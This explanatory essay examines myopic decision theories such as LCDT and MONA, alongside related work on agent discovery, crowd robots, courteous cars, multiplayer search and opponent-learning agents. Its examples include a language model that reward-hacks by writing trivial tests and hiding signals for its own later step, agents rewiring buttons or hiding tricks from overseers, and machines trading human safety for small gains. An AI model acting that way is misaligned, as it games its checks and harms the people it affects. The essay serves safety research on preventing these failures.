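The premise is hard to deny, but the contradiction does not always affect the decision. If the agent's utility depends only on the shade, the model's error about who can climb the tree makes no difference. The contradiction matters when the agent's utility depends on the impossible combination, for example on where a burned kite goes when its owner pulls the string.

Collman asked for a case in which an LCDT agent changed a person's options and still drew consistent conclusions about the result. Shimi answered that there was no such case, and that a useful agent did not need one, because imitating HCH does not require changing anyone's options. Collman replied that he was claiming that almost any act changes people's options, not that useful tasks require such changes.

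### Two ways to draw the same kite

The agent's prediction also depends on how someone drew the graph before the cut. One modeller might say that the kite exists if and only if the agent has not burned it. Another might say that it exists if and only if the man is able to fly it. In an accurate model these rules always agree, but they give different graphs:

burning → kite → man's choice

burning → man's options → kite

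In the first graph, LCDT cuts the arrow from the kite to the man's choice, so burning still destroys the kite. In the second graph, if LCDT counts the man's options as part of his decision, it cuts the arrow from burning to his options, so the kite survives with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does.

Suppose the kite is blocking the agent's camera, and a clear view has a utility of 1. With the first graph, burning the kite is worth 1 and a remark about the weather is worth 0, so the agent burns it. With the second, both acts are worth 0.1 and the agent is indifferent. Whether the agent prefers to burn the man's kite therefore depends on which graph is used, but the two graphs were equivalent before the cut and LCDT has no rule for choosing between them.

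### Nonsense that still computes

Holtman compared the man in the model to a mime. After the agent burns the kite, the man still makes the gestures of flying it and may even hold a string, but nothing is on the end of it. Holtman found this weird but would not call it a contradiction. Every node in a causal model has a function that computes its value from its inputs, so the model always gives each act a score.

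The score may still be nonsense. If the agent learned its functions from data, that data included no examples of anyone steering a kite that did not exist, so the function for the kite's position might return anything. Holtman thought that very distorted models could lead to ineffective, inappropriate or dangerous acts. But he also thought that designers could choose a distortion that removed some dangerous incentives and left the agent otherwise fairly good at its job. His own planning worlds rely on this idea.

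Collman accepted that the model could be computed. By "incoherent" he meant that it did not correspond to any distribution over real worlds, because different parts of it gave the kite different probabilities of existing. He and Holtman therefore both worried that a bad model would produce bad decisions.

Byrnes looked for a more sympathetic reading in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, so smokers often get cancer although smoking does not cause it. A CDT agent may expect to have cancer if it smokes, but it does not count the cancer as an effect of smoking. Perhaps an LCDT agent could regard the man's missing kite in the same way, as a fact settled before it acted. Byrnes was not satisfied with this, because the causal story about the kite, unlike the one about the lesion, is not believable. He argued that an agent capable of building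 a causal model could work out that the model should include the missing link.

Hubinger accepted the contradiction and asked what harm it would do. It arises only when the agent makes a decision, and he thought such an agent could still imitate HCH. He also did not require every decision to be sensible, as long as any misbehaviour showed up in training, where designers could correct it.

This answer works best when the nonsense is the same in training and in deployment. An agent that burns kites in training will probably burn them later, and its designers can correct it. But a learned function that gives arbitrary results for impossible situations may happen to give harmless ones throughout training. The agent would then misbehave for the first time in deployment, without having hidden anything.

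### Collman's repair

Collman suggested a way to remove the contradiction. Designers would add a node immediately after the agent's decision, containing a prediction of the options that other people will have. All the other consequences of the act would have to run through this node:

burning → predicted options → everything else

When the agent decides, it treats the new node as another agent's decision and cuts the arrow into it. Suppose the man will not fly his kite for another two months. The agent works out what happens in the meantime from the predicted options, which stay at their prior values. In the model, the kite survives those two months with probability 0.9 and the man can fly it with the same probability, so the two do not conflict.

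The drawback is that burning the kite no longer works. Most other acts would also seem to do very little, since the model would add whatever later events were needed to cancel their effects. Collman was unsure whether the repair left the agent with anything useful to do, or even whether it could be made to work in general. He also thought it would do nothing about harmful side effects.

### Small gains and large harms

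An agent can cause harm without wanting to, and LCDT makes some harms invisible to it. Suppose that the utility of an outcome is the sum of two parts: *g*(*a*), which depends only on the agent's act, and *h*(*b*), which depends only on what another person does. CDT gives an act the value

*g*(*a*) + Σ P(*b* | *a*) *h*(*b*)

while LCDT gives it the value

*g*(*a*) + Σ q(*b*) *h*(*b*)

Under LCDT, the second term is the same for every act, so the agent picks the act with the largest *g*(*a*). It will accept any loss in the second term for the smallest gain in the first.

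For example, a machine controls a lamp that lights a warning sign beside a mine shaft. Switching the lamp off saves electricity, which has a utility of 0.01, and the designers have given a worker's fall into the shaft a utility of −1,000. A worker walks into the shaft with probability 0.01 if he can read the sign and 0.5 if he cannot. The machine's prior gives a probability of 0.5 to each of its two acts, leaving the lamp on and switching it off, so the prior probability that the worker walks in is 0.255.

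| Act | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lamp on | −10 | −255 |
| Switch the lamp off | −499.99 | −254.99 |

A CDT machine leaves the lamp on, but an LCDT machine switches it off to save electricity, even though its utility function gives great weight to the worker's safety. The LCDT machine still would not push him into the shaft, because that harm does not depend on any choice he makes.

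The agent that deletes itself to free up disk space, which was Collman's own example, makes the same kind of trade. As with the kite, the result depends on the graph:

deletion → free space

deletion → size of later self → free space

With the first graph, deletion frees the space and has no downside in the model, so even a tiny gain is enough to justify it. With the second, if the later self's size counts as part of that later agent, the size stays fixed and deletion gains nothing.

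Collman concluded that an LCDT agent with almost any goal would behave unacceptably wherever its acts could harm people in this way. Hubinger again relied on training to expose such behaviour. He added that an agent whose goal was to imitate HCH would have no small gains to pursue elsewhere, and that HCH would not delete itself to save space.

Designers can restore a deleted program from a backup, but not a worker who has fallen down a shaft. Collman still thought that training itself might be dangerous. Hubinger's method is safe only if the agent makes its early mistakes somewhere they do no lasting damage, such as in a simulation. That simulation would have to model well how workers behave when a sign goes dark.

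### The rewired buttons

LCDT prevents an agent from trying to change what someone chooses. It does not prevent the agent from changing what the choice does. Collman imagined an agent that rewires two buttons, A and B, so that each has the other's consequences. The graph has two arrows into the result:

rewiring → result ← person's choice

Suppose an LCDT agent can rewire the buttons that a person will choose between. LCDT cuts any arrow from the rewiring to the person's choice, but it keeps the arrow from the rewiring to the result. The agent can therefore predict which button the person will press and make that button do what the agent wants.

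Suppose button A releases water and button B releases fuel. The person wants water, and with probability 0.9 she presses the button she believes releases it. The agent gains 10 if fuel comes out. It can leave the buttons alone, swap the wires openly and lose 1, or swap them secretly and lose 2. If it swaps them openly, she notices and adjusts. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to leaving the buttons alone and 0.1 to an open swap, so it expects her to press A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

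| Act | Expected utility under LCDT | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the buttons alone | 1.8 | 1 |
| Swap the wires openly | 7.2 | 0 |
| Swap the wires secretly | 6.2 | 7 |

A CDT agent swaps them secretly. An LCDT agent swaps them openly because, in its model, secrecy lowers the payoff by 1 and doesn't change what she presses.

Shimi classed this as "myopic defection" rather than deception, since the agent would do it in front of an overseer. Collman thought this was nearly right, but said the agent would make no effort either to hide the swap or to reveal it, because it has no incentive to do either. He agreed that deliberate concealment was the greater worry.

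Designers could still end up with an agent whose tricks are hidden. If the easiest place to swap the button's wires happens to be inside a sealed box, the agent will do it there, and an overseer may see nothing. Designers correct the agent each time they notice a rewired button, but the tricks they miss remain. After enough rounds of correction, the remaining tricks may all be hidden ones, even though the agent never tried to deceive anyone.

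Collman stated a stronger requirement than LCDT's. The agent would have to believe that it could not influence other people's decisions or the effects of those decisions. But a ban on influencing anything downstream of another agent would remove most of what makes LCDT useful. The seller's earnings depend on where the rival goes, so she could no longer affect her own earnings. Similarly, an agent that imitates HCH could no longer affect its score, because the score depends on HCH's action as well as its own.

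### People as machinery

All of LCDT's protection depends on labels. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* concedes that its guarantees disappear if the agent models a human as a mechanism in which no single part counts as an agent. The man at the door, for example, could represent his colleague like this:

sound → ears → brain cells → muscles → door

If none of these nodes is labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no links. Asking is then worth 7 to him and lying about the manager 8.5, as under CDT, so he lies.

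One commenter expected something like this once systems became intelligent enough. An agent might sincerely believe it could never influence a person and still find inputs to a "biological neural net" that produced what it wanted. It might believe it could never influence its future self and still change a few logic gates in its own processor. Or it might notice that people did Y in 90% of the cases where similar agents did X, and plan around that statistic without asking why it held.

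Shimi thought the plan based on statistics assumed a faulty version of LCDT, because a proper one would drop the learned relation when deciding. For the brain cells and the logic gates, he wanted a model that represented these as parts of an agent and still treated the whole agent as beyond its influence. An LCDT author also used the commenter's reasoning to argue the other way. If the concept of an agent is so natural to learn, a capable system should be good at labelling agents, or should at least label too many things as agents.

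A hostile agent could also influence an LCDT agent through something that doesn't need to be labelled as an agent. Another commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy for a particular act. If the LCDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001 to being a copy. A very simple program could check the act and give the reward. Because this program is not an agent, LCDT still models how it responds to the act, and the LCDT agent does what the hostile agent wants. The commenter suggested that better beliefs about such copies or a different decision theory might solve the problem.

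Even an honest attempt at labelling may fail because the nodes are too large. Holtman pointed out that a single node often represents a large part of the surroundings, such as some vases, a conveyor belt and the people beside it. If designers label this node as an agent, the system cannot plan to use the conveyor belt, but if they leave it unlabelled, the system is free to manipulate the people. They could split the node in two, but this may be difficult in a machine-learned model. Holtman thought that imperfect labels would still suppress some forms of manipulation.

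### Agents that appear inside a simulation

The labelling problem also arises inside an LCDT agent that imitates HCH. Hubinger hoped that such an agent would simulate the humans in HCH without creating any agents. Collman doubted that this was possible even in principle. If a simulation gives the same output as a person for every input, it behaves like an agent whenever the person does. He argued that a test that failed to label such a simulation as an agent would be too narrow to trust.

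Designers could represent the simulation as many parts, none of them an agent. But they could represent a human being the same way, and LCDT must not treat people as things it may influence merely because someone has divided them into parts. Collman saw one possible solution. A simulation might match the person only for the limited range of inputs that the task required, and it might then lack some of the properties that make the person an agent.

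An LCDT agent could also create other agents by accident. When it adjusts part of its simulation to make it more useful, the change might occasionally turn that part into something that reasons and chooses. The LCDT agent does not want to create other agents, but it has no reason to guard against doing so, since it does not expect to influence anything they do. Collman thought that an agent completely indifferent to its influence on something could not reliably avoid creating it.

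An adjustment might then raise the probability of some output to 0.99 along an ordinary path, while the agent still assumed a probability of 0.5 along a path through one of the new agents. Hubinger replied that every theory based on CDT has trouble dividing a decision into the smaller computations that produce it. He hoped a better way of representing causes would help, but Collman expected the difficulty to remain however one drew the model.

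### Labels from human concepts

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* offers some early ideas about where the labels could come from. A system trained on a lot of human writing may already have the concept of an agent, because people refer to agents constantly, and it might apply the label without special training. Designers could also teach it to copy how people explain something's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. People take this stance towards cars, computers and the weather, so a system that copied them would tend to label too many things as agents.

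Labelling a non-agent as an agent is the safer mistake, but it can stop the system from doing useful things. An LCDT agent that labelled its car as an agent would have no reason to turn the steering wheel. In Holtman's example of a sensor that supplies the reward, labelling the sensor as an agent would leave the system indifferent to everything.

Shimi and Hubinger also considered moving from causal graphs to finite factored sets, which describe a set of possible worlds as combinations of independent factors instead of starting from a fixed list of variables. They hoped this would make features such as agents easier to infer, but had not worked out how. They thought an overseer with reliable labels might be able to check whether a system was using LCDT and whether its labelled graph was acceptable. The check could still reject a system that was myopic in some other way.

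### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding the decision nodes by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its acts affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would choose different prices if it knew its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly may block the water as well as any agent could, but it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

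Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

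and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. The graph runs from its choice to its position to the cheese it gets:

choice → position → cheese

The experimenter does not know in advance that the first node is a decision. The test has four steps.

1. Give every node a mechanism node, as in any mechanised causal graph. For the position, this is the chance of slipping. For the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right. For the choice, it is the mouse's rule for choosing.
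2. Take each pair of nodes in turn, hold everything else fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
3. Look at each arrow from one mechanism to another, and call it terminal if it passes two further checks. The response must continue when the first mechanism's node can no longer affect anything later, and it must stop when the second mechanism's node can no longer affect anything later.
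4. Label a node as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left. If she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it also learns to go left. The second step therefore draws arrows from the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice to the mouse's rule.

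Only the arrow from the cheese is terminal. It passes the first check because nothing comes after the cheese in the graph, so the mouse still cares where the cheese is when the cheese's later effects are removed. It passes the second check because the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice no longer affects its position. The arrow from the ice fails the first check because the mouse stops caring about the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. The test therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility, while the position is only a means to the cheese.

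The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, so the experimenter might keep the cheese in its new place for many rounds and watch how the mouse behaves once it has adjusted. Moving the cheese for one round without warning would show nothing, just as forcing one worker to attend university without telling the firm does not change the firm's hiring rule.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond as well as possible to every change and break ties in a fixed way. Terminal arrows may enter only the mechanisms of decisions. The experimenter must be able to make each node depend on its causes in any way. Every agent's decisions and utilities must form a single connected group. Under weaker conditions, the method can still find a decision if the graph includes something that matters enough to the agent, but it may also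 label other things as decisions.

LCDT requires decisions to be labelled as decisions, but the labels don't have to identify which agent makes each one, because an LCDT agent cuts the links to its own later decisions as well as to other agents'.

### What the test would leave unprotected

People usually pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. If someone told the colleague that opening the door would now set off a fire alarm, she would probably leave it shut, but the door would still open whenever anyone pushed it. The test therefore labels her and not the door, as LCDT requires.

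Machines are harder to classify. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to changes in the world but the finished policy generally does not.

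An LCDT agent that labelled only systems that passed the test on their own could therefore manipulate many other AI systems. For example, the frozen model in the MONA loan experiment would probably go unlabelled, so LCDT would not remove the other model's incentive to signal to it. Testing the frozen model together with the process that trained it would change the result, but designers would have to decide when to do that.

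Beliefs may also go unlabelled. A belief that simply follows the evidence a person has seen does not depend on what the belief will lead to, so it is not a decision on this definition. If an agent's utility depended directly on what people believed, it would still have a reason to mislead them under LCDT. LCDT removes that reason only when the beliefs matter because of the choices people then make.

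Correct labels are not always enough to reveal what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues reconsider the recommender that Everitt and colleagues redesigned to maximise predicted clicks. If its designers build the prediction from past data about users, then a change in how posts affect opinions will change the data, the predictions and eventually the recommender's policy:

how posts change opinions → how the system predicts clicks → recommender's policy

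The recommender thus adapts to how it influences people, although the ordinary graph has no path from their changed opinions to its reward. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a prediction made in a different way, but the same ordinary graph fits both ways of making it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such graphs are a reliable guide to incentives only when no mechanisms except those of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

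The choice of variables can also change how many agents the test finds. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" estimates the reward for each possible act and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose. A graph that treats the actor as ordinary machinery wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to control the reward. With all the variables included, the test finds two agents, the actor and the critic. A coarser graph of the same system has only one agent, which does have an incentive to control the reward. The two-agent and one-agent graphs are both accurate, but LCDT would cut different links in each.

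The same dependence on variables leaves the case of the brain cells unsolved. Suppose a graph includes every cell in the colleague's brain. When someone tells her about the fire alarm, the news arrives as a signal from her ears, and each cell can keep responding to its inputs by the same rules. Her behaviour changes although no single mechanism in the graph does, so the test may identify no decision node. It would identify one if the graph represented her choice as a single node, but somebody would already have had to decide to represent her that way.

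## Tests in working systems: crowds, traffic, board games and learning agents

Designers of working systems usually settle the labelling problem by hand. They program a robot to track people, or give a game program a list of players. They then have to decide how the system should expect those agents to behave. The systems below were not tests of LCDT or its variants, but each treats other agents as responsive, fixed or hostile, so its results are some evidence of how well that assumption works in practice.

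### Robots in crowds

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described a common failure of robots that move among pedestrians, which they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops.

One cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will walk. The robot allows for so many possible paths that together they block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that better predictions are not enough to solve this. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was going could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for each other, and a gap may open only when somebody starts to move into it.

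Suppose a pedestrian steps aside with probability 0.9 if the robot advances and 0.1 if it waits. Advancing is worth 10 to the robot if she steps aside and −20 if she does not, and waiting is worth 0. Under CDT, advancing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the robot advances. Under Nash CDT, the robot expects her to block it, so it waits.

Under LCDT, the decision depends on the robot's prior over its own actions. If the robot is certain it will wait, it expects her to step aside with probability only 0.1, which makes advancing worth −17, so it waits. If it is certain it will advance, it expects her to step aside with probability 0.9, so it advances. Both priors are self-consistent, and the robot advances only if its prior probability of advancing is above about 0.71. An LCDT robot can therefore cross a crowd, but one that has learned to expect itself to stop will keep stopping.

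Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming they would all try to avoid colliding. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended this model to allow for people's different possible destinations and tested it in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended model, although ignoring cooperation might seem more cautious.

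*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) later reduced freezing in another way. Its robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the area where it might get stuck or be in their way, and steers around it. In difficult scenes, it froze over 80% less often than robots using earlier methods, and its success rate was up to 50% higher. A robot can thus avoid many freezes by taking another route, if there is one, instead of counting on people to move.

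### Cars that influence drivers

A car joining a busy motorway faces a similar problem, because a gap may appear only if another driver slows down. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes several ways planners predict what that driver will do. The simplest planners assume she will keep her present speed. Others treat her and the car as a team with a shared goal, or as players in a game who have different goals and influence each other.

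Sadigh and colleagues took the game approach in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Their car predicts how a human driver will respond to each possible manoeuvre, then picks the one with the best result, much as a CDT agent would. It could merge in front of another driver because it expected her to brake. At a crossing, it could reverse slightly to encourage the other driver to go first. A car that treated the other driver's behaviour as fixed would have no reason to do either.

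*Courteous Autonomous Cars* warns that planners of this kind were making cars more aggressive. A car that predicts others will brake to avoid a crash can take advantage of their caution. The paper adds a courtesy term to the car's objective, which penalises it for making things worse for the other driver. With this term, the car leaves more space when it merges. The term also helped to explain human driving in real traffic data, which suggests that human drivers are not purely selfish.

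The courteous car still predicts people's responses accurately and uses those predictions. Only its utilities have changed, as a defender of CDT recommended for the man tempted to lie to his colleague. The change is easier to make for driving than for deception, because designers can estimate the delay or discomfort that a manoeuvre causes another driver.

Influencing people can also be a way to learn about them. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car must estimate how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If it only observes her following at its own speed, it infers that she wants to go no faster, so it acts to make her reveal her preference. If she wants to travel faster than a cutoff, set at 23 metres per second in one simulation, the car looks for the widest gap in the inner lane and brakes as they approach it, blocking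 her so that she changes lanes.

An LCDT car would assign no benefit to the probing or the braking, because both work by changing what the human driver does. It could learn from a reaction it happened to cause, but it would never act in order to cause one. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) proposes using such influence to arrange drivers so that a road can carry more vehicles, which LCDT would also rule out.

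### Paranoid search in board games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can safely assume that its opponent wants it to do badly, but with three or more players this assumption may be false. Max^n search, which Luckhart and Irani introduced in 1986, assumes that each player pursues their own score. Paranoid search, which Sturtevant and Korf described in 2000, assumes that all the other players combine against the player whose turn it is. Like Nash CDT, paranoid search applies the maximin rule.

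Suppose Ann is playing a three-player game and can move right for a guaranteed score of 4. If she moves left, Bob chooses between two endings. One gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and the other gives Ann 8 and Bob 5. Max^n search predicts that Bob will choose the ending that gives him 5, so it selects the left move, for which it expects Ann to score 8. Paranoid search predicts that he will choose the ending that gives her 1, so it selects the right move.

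The paranoid assumption saves time, however. Once the program has calculated that moving right gives Ann 4 and that Bob could hold her to 1 on the left, it can reject the left move without examining Bob's other options. Max^n search has to examine them, because Bob might prefer one of them. Skipping moves in this way is called alpha-beta pruning, and it often lets paranoid search look further ahead in the same time. A false assumption about opponents can therefore improve a program's play if the benefit of looking further ahead outweighs the errors the assumption causes.

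Early comparisons gave mixed results. According to *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022), paranoid search did better than max^n in four-player chess. In three-player Chinese checkers, researchers added each algorithm's assumption about opponents to a method that samples possible continuations of the game, and max^n did better.

Cohen-Solal (2026) ran a much larger comparison on eight games in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*. Each program took every seat in turn against opponents using max^n, with ten seconds per move. Each program played 2,700 matches of each three-player game and 3,600 of each four-player game. The programs judged positions with 30 different evaluation functions for each game, learned through self-play. The scores below count a win as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100. Negative scores are normal because a player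 who wins one four-player game in four and loses the rest averages −50.

| Game | Paranoid | Max^n |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrothello (Othello for four) | −81 | −48 |
| Triinversion (Othello for three) | −36 | −33 |
| Blokus | −37 | −47 |
| Threehex | −24 | −32 |
| Quadamazons | −39 | −45 |
| Separed Teamhex | −9 | −13 |
| Three-player Hex | −1 | −4 |
| Hey, That's My Fish! | −25 | −28 |
| Average over all matches | −33.5 | −32.7 |

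The two methods' average scores are too close to show which is better, because paranoid search does very badly in one game, Quadrothello. It scores higher in six of the eight games, although some of the margins are small, and without Quadrothello it would be more than four points ahead on average. Cohen-Solal concludes that assuming hostility is a very poor guide in that game, despite the computing time it saves.

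When the programs had only one second per move, max^n did better than paranoid search on average. Cohen-Solal attributes this to pruning, which adds less look-ahead in a short search and so offsets less of the harm from paranoid search's false assumption. This supports the view that paranoid search does well because it is fast, not because it models opponents accurately.

The best program kept the max^n assumption but searched more efficiently. It repeatedly extended whichever line of play looked most promising, then chose the move it had explored most often. It scored −16.5 on average and was the best or joint best in every game except Blokus, where paranoid search won. Programs can therefore look further ahead without assuming that opponents are hostile, and they usually do better that way.

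The opponents in these matches all used max^n, so they never deliberately teamed up against anyone. Paranoid search might do better against people who gang up on the leader.

### Agents that anticipate how others learn

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other scores −3. Defecting therefore always scores 1 point more than cooperating in the current round. The iterated version repeats the game, so players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. An LCDT agent would still defect every time, because it treats the other player's later moves as fixed.

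Many learning programs make a related mistake. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose policies consist of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. A "naive" learner adjusts its policy to improve its own return while assuming that the other agent's policy will stay the same. Unlike an LCDT agent, it can account for how that policy responds to its moves, but it ignores how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns.

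The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, called LOLA after the paper's title, predicts the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the agents' expected returns. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent is about to make. That change depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can influence it. If each policy were a single number, the LOLA agent would change its own by

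δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where δ and η are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the other agent's policy matters to the LOLA agent, and the last factor measures how the LOLA agent's policy changes what the other agent learns.

In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners nearly always ended up defecting and scored −1.98 per round on average. Pairs of LOLA agents scored −1.06. Their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive pairs. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. The other agent therefore scores higher by cooperating and learns to do so.

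Foerster and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, including a "second-order" agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order | −1.14 | −1.17 |

If either agent in a naive pair switched to LOLA, both would gain, though the one that switched would gain more. Looking a further step ahead did not help against a LOLA agent.

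These agents could see each other's exact policies, which is rarely possible in practice. In a harder test called the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to work out the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

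Another weakness of LOLA is that when both agents use it, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The two firms in the earlier example would have the same problem if both tried to lead. Each would produce 60 and expect the other to cut back to 30, and the price would fall to zero.

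*COLA* tries to make each agent's assumption about how the other learns match how the other actually learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes LOLA less sensitive to how a program represents its policy, a sensitivity that had made cooperation unreliable in larger neural networks. *LOQA* (2024) adapts the idea to opponents that use Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each act will bring. All three still assume that other agents respond, but change how the agent predicts the response.

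### When short-sighted training fails

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that short-sighted training does not always make an agent short-sighted. The paper is about systems that change their own future inputs, such as a recommender that makes its users' tastes easier to predict.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating increases the agent's reward in the next round, but defecting gives it more in the current one. The experimenters intended the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it learned to cooperate, it was acting as though it also cared about future reward.

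Simple learning methods passed, but population-based training caused problems. This method trains several learners together and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With the payoffs above, a learner that always cooperates with itself scores −1 per round, and one that always defects scores −2. Selection therefore keeps the cooperators without any learner having to plan ahead, even though each cooperator could gain 1 immediately by defecting.

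Q-learning also sometimes failed, even without a selection process. One possible reason is that an agent tends to repeat its actions. It then cooperates mostly when it has just cooperated and rewards are high, so it may attribute to its current action a benefit that came from the previous one. The seller would make the same kind of mistake if she misread her records of what her rival did on rainy days.

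The second test is a forecasting task. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step. This false forecast adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's whole variance from the error at the next step, so it reduces total expected error whenever that variance is noticeably above 0.25. Ordinary training again produced programs that avoided the false forecast, while population-based training could produce programs that made it often.

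Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated recommender. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Treutlein and Hudson saw this danger in keeping whichever training method gets the best total score.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that improved its future inputs would leave before benefiting. This context swapping worked in both simple tests but not in the recommender. The recommender result matters more for practical use because the recommender is the closest of the three to a real product.

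### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

A myopic agent still needs some way to carry out long projects. An LCDT agent relies on its prior over its own later choices, while a MONA agent relies on an overseer whose approval is part of each step's reward.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model's first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and its second on how many of them the code passed. Ordinary training and MONA used the same two rewards, but ordinary training also counted the code's later success toward the reward for writing the tests, so it rewarded the model for writing easy ones.

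After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the training reward but lower on a separate set of good tests.

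The loan experiment gives a clearer standard for detecting cheating. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The MONA model scored about 0.4, while the model with ordinary training scored higher, which it could do only by using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the summaries to a separate, frozen model to see whether the cheating depended on cooperation between the original model's two steps. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model could use the hints in the summaries almost as well as the original model. Later, the original model did much better than the frozen model, because it had learned to put signals in the summaries for its own second step.

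In the camera task, the experimenters could vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. Agents that planned further ahead cheated more. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with quite inaccurate approval, some settings gave good performance without cheating. In another run, the experimenters started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from cheating, rather than only keeping it from discovering the cheat.

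MONA does not prevent single-step cheats, such as code that looks up each test's expected answer. Agents trained with it also miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until later in the match. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor well enough by other means.

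MONA's safety depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest method that Farquhar and colleagues list, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves steps that would help. The overseer could instead predict how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, which allows more kinds of plan. Riskier methods let the overseer or the AI system try out the rest of the task in a simulator. If approval depends on what really happens afterwards, MONA becomes ordinary training.

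In his 2026 follow-up, Heath trained two models to produce the learned approval signal. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheat, and he subtracted the second estimate from the first. None of the settings he tried brought back frequent cheating, but he ran most of them only once. He acknowledged that the training was short and that the approval signal may have been too weak to teach the agents anything, including how to cheat. He has proposed longer runs, as well as tests in which approval comes from simulated outcomes.
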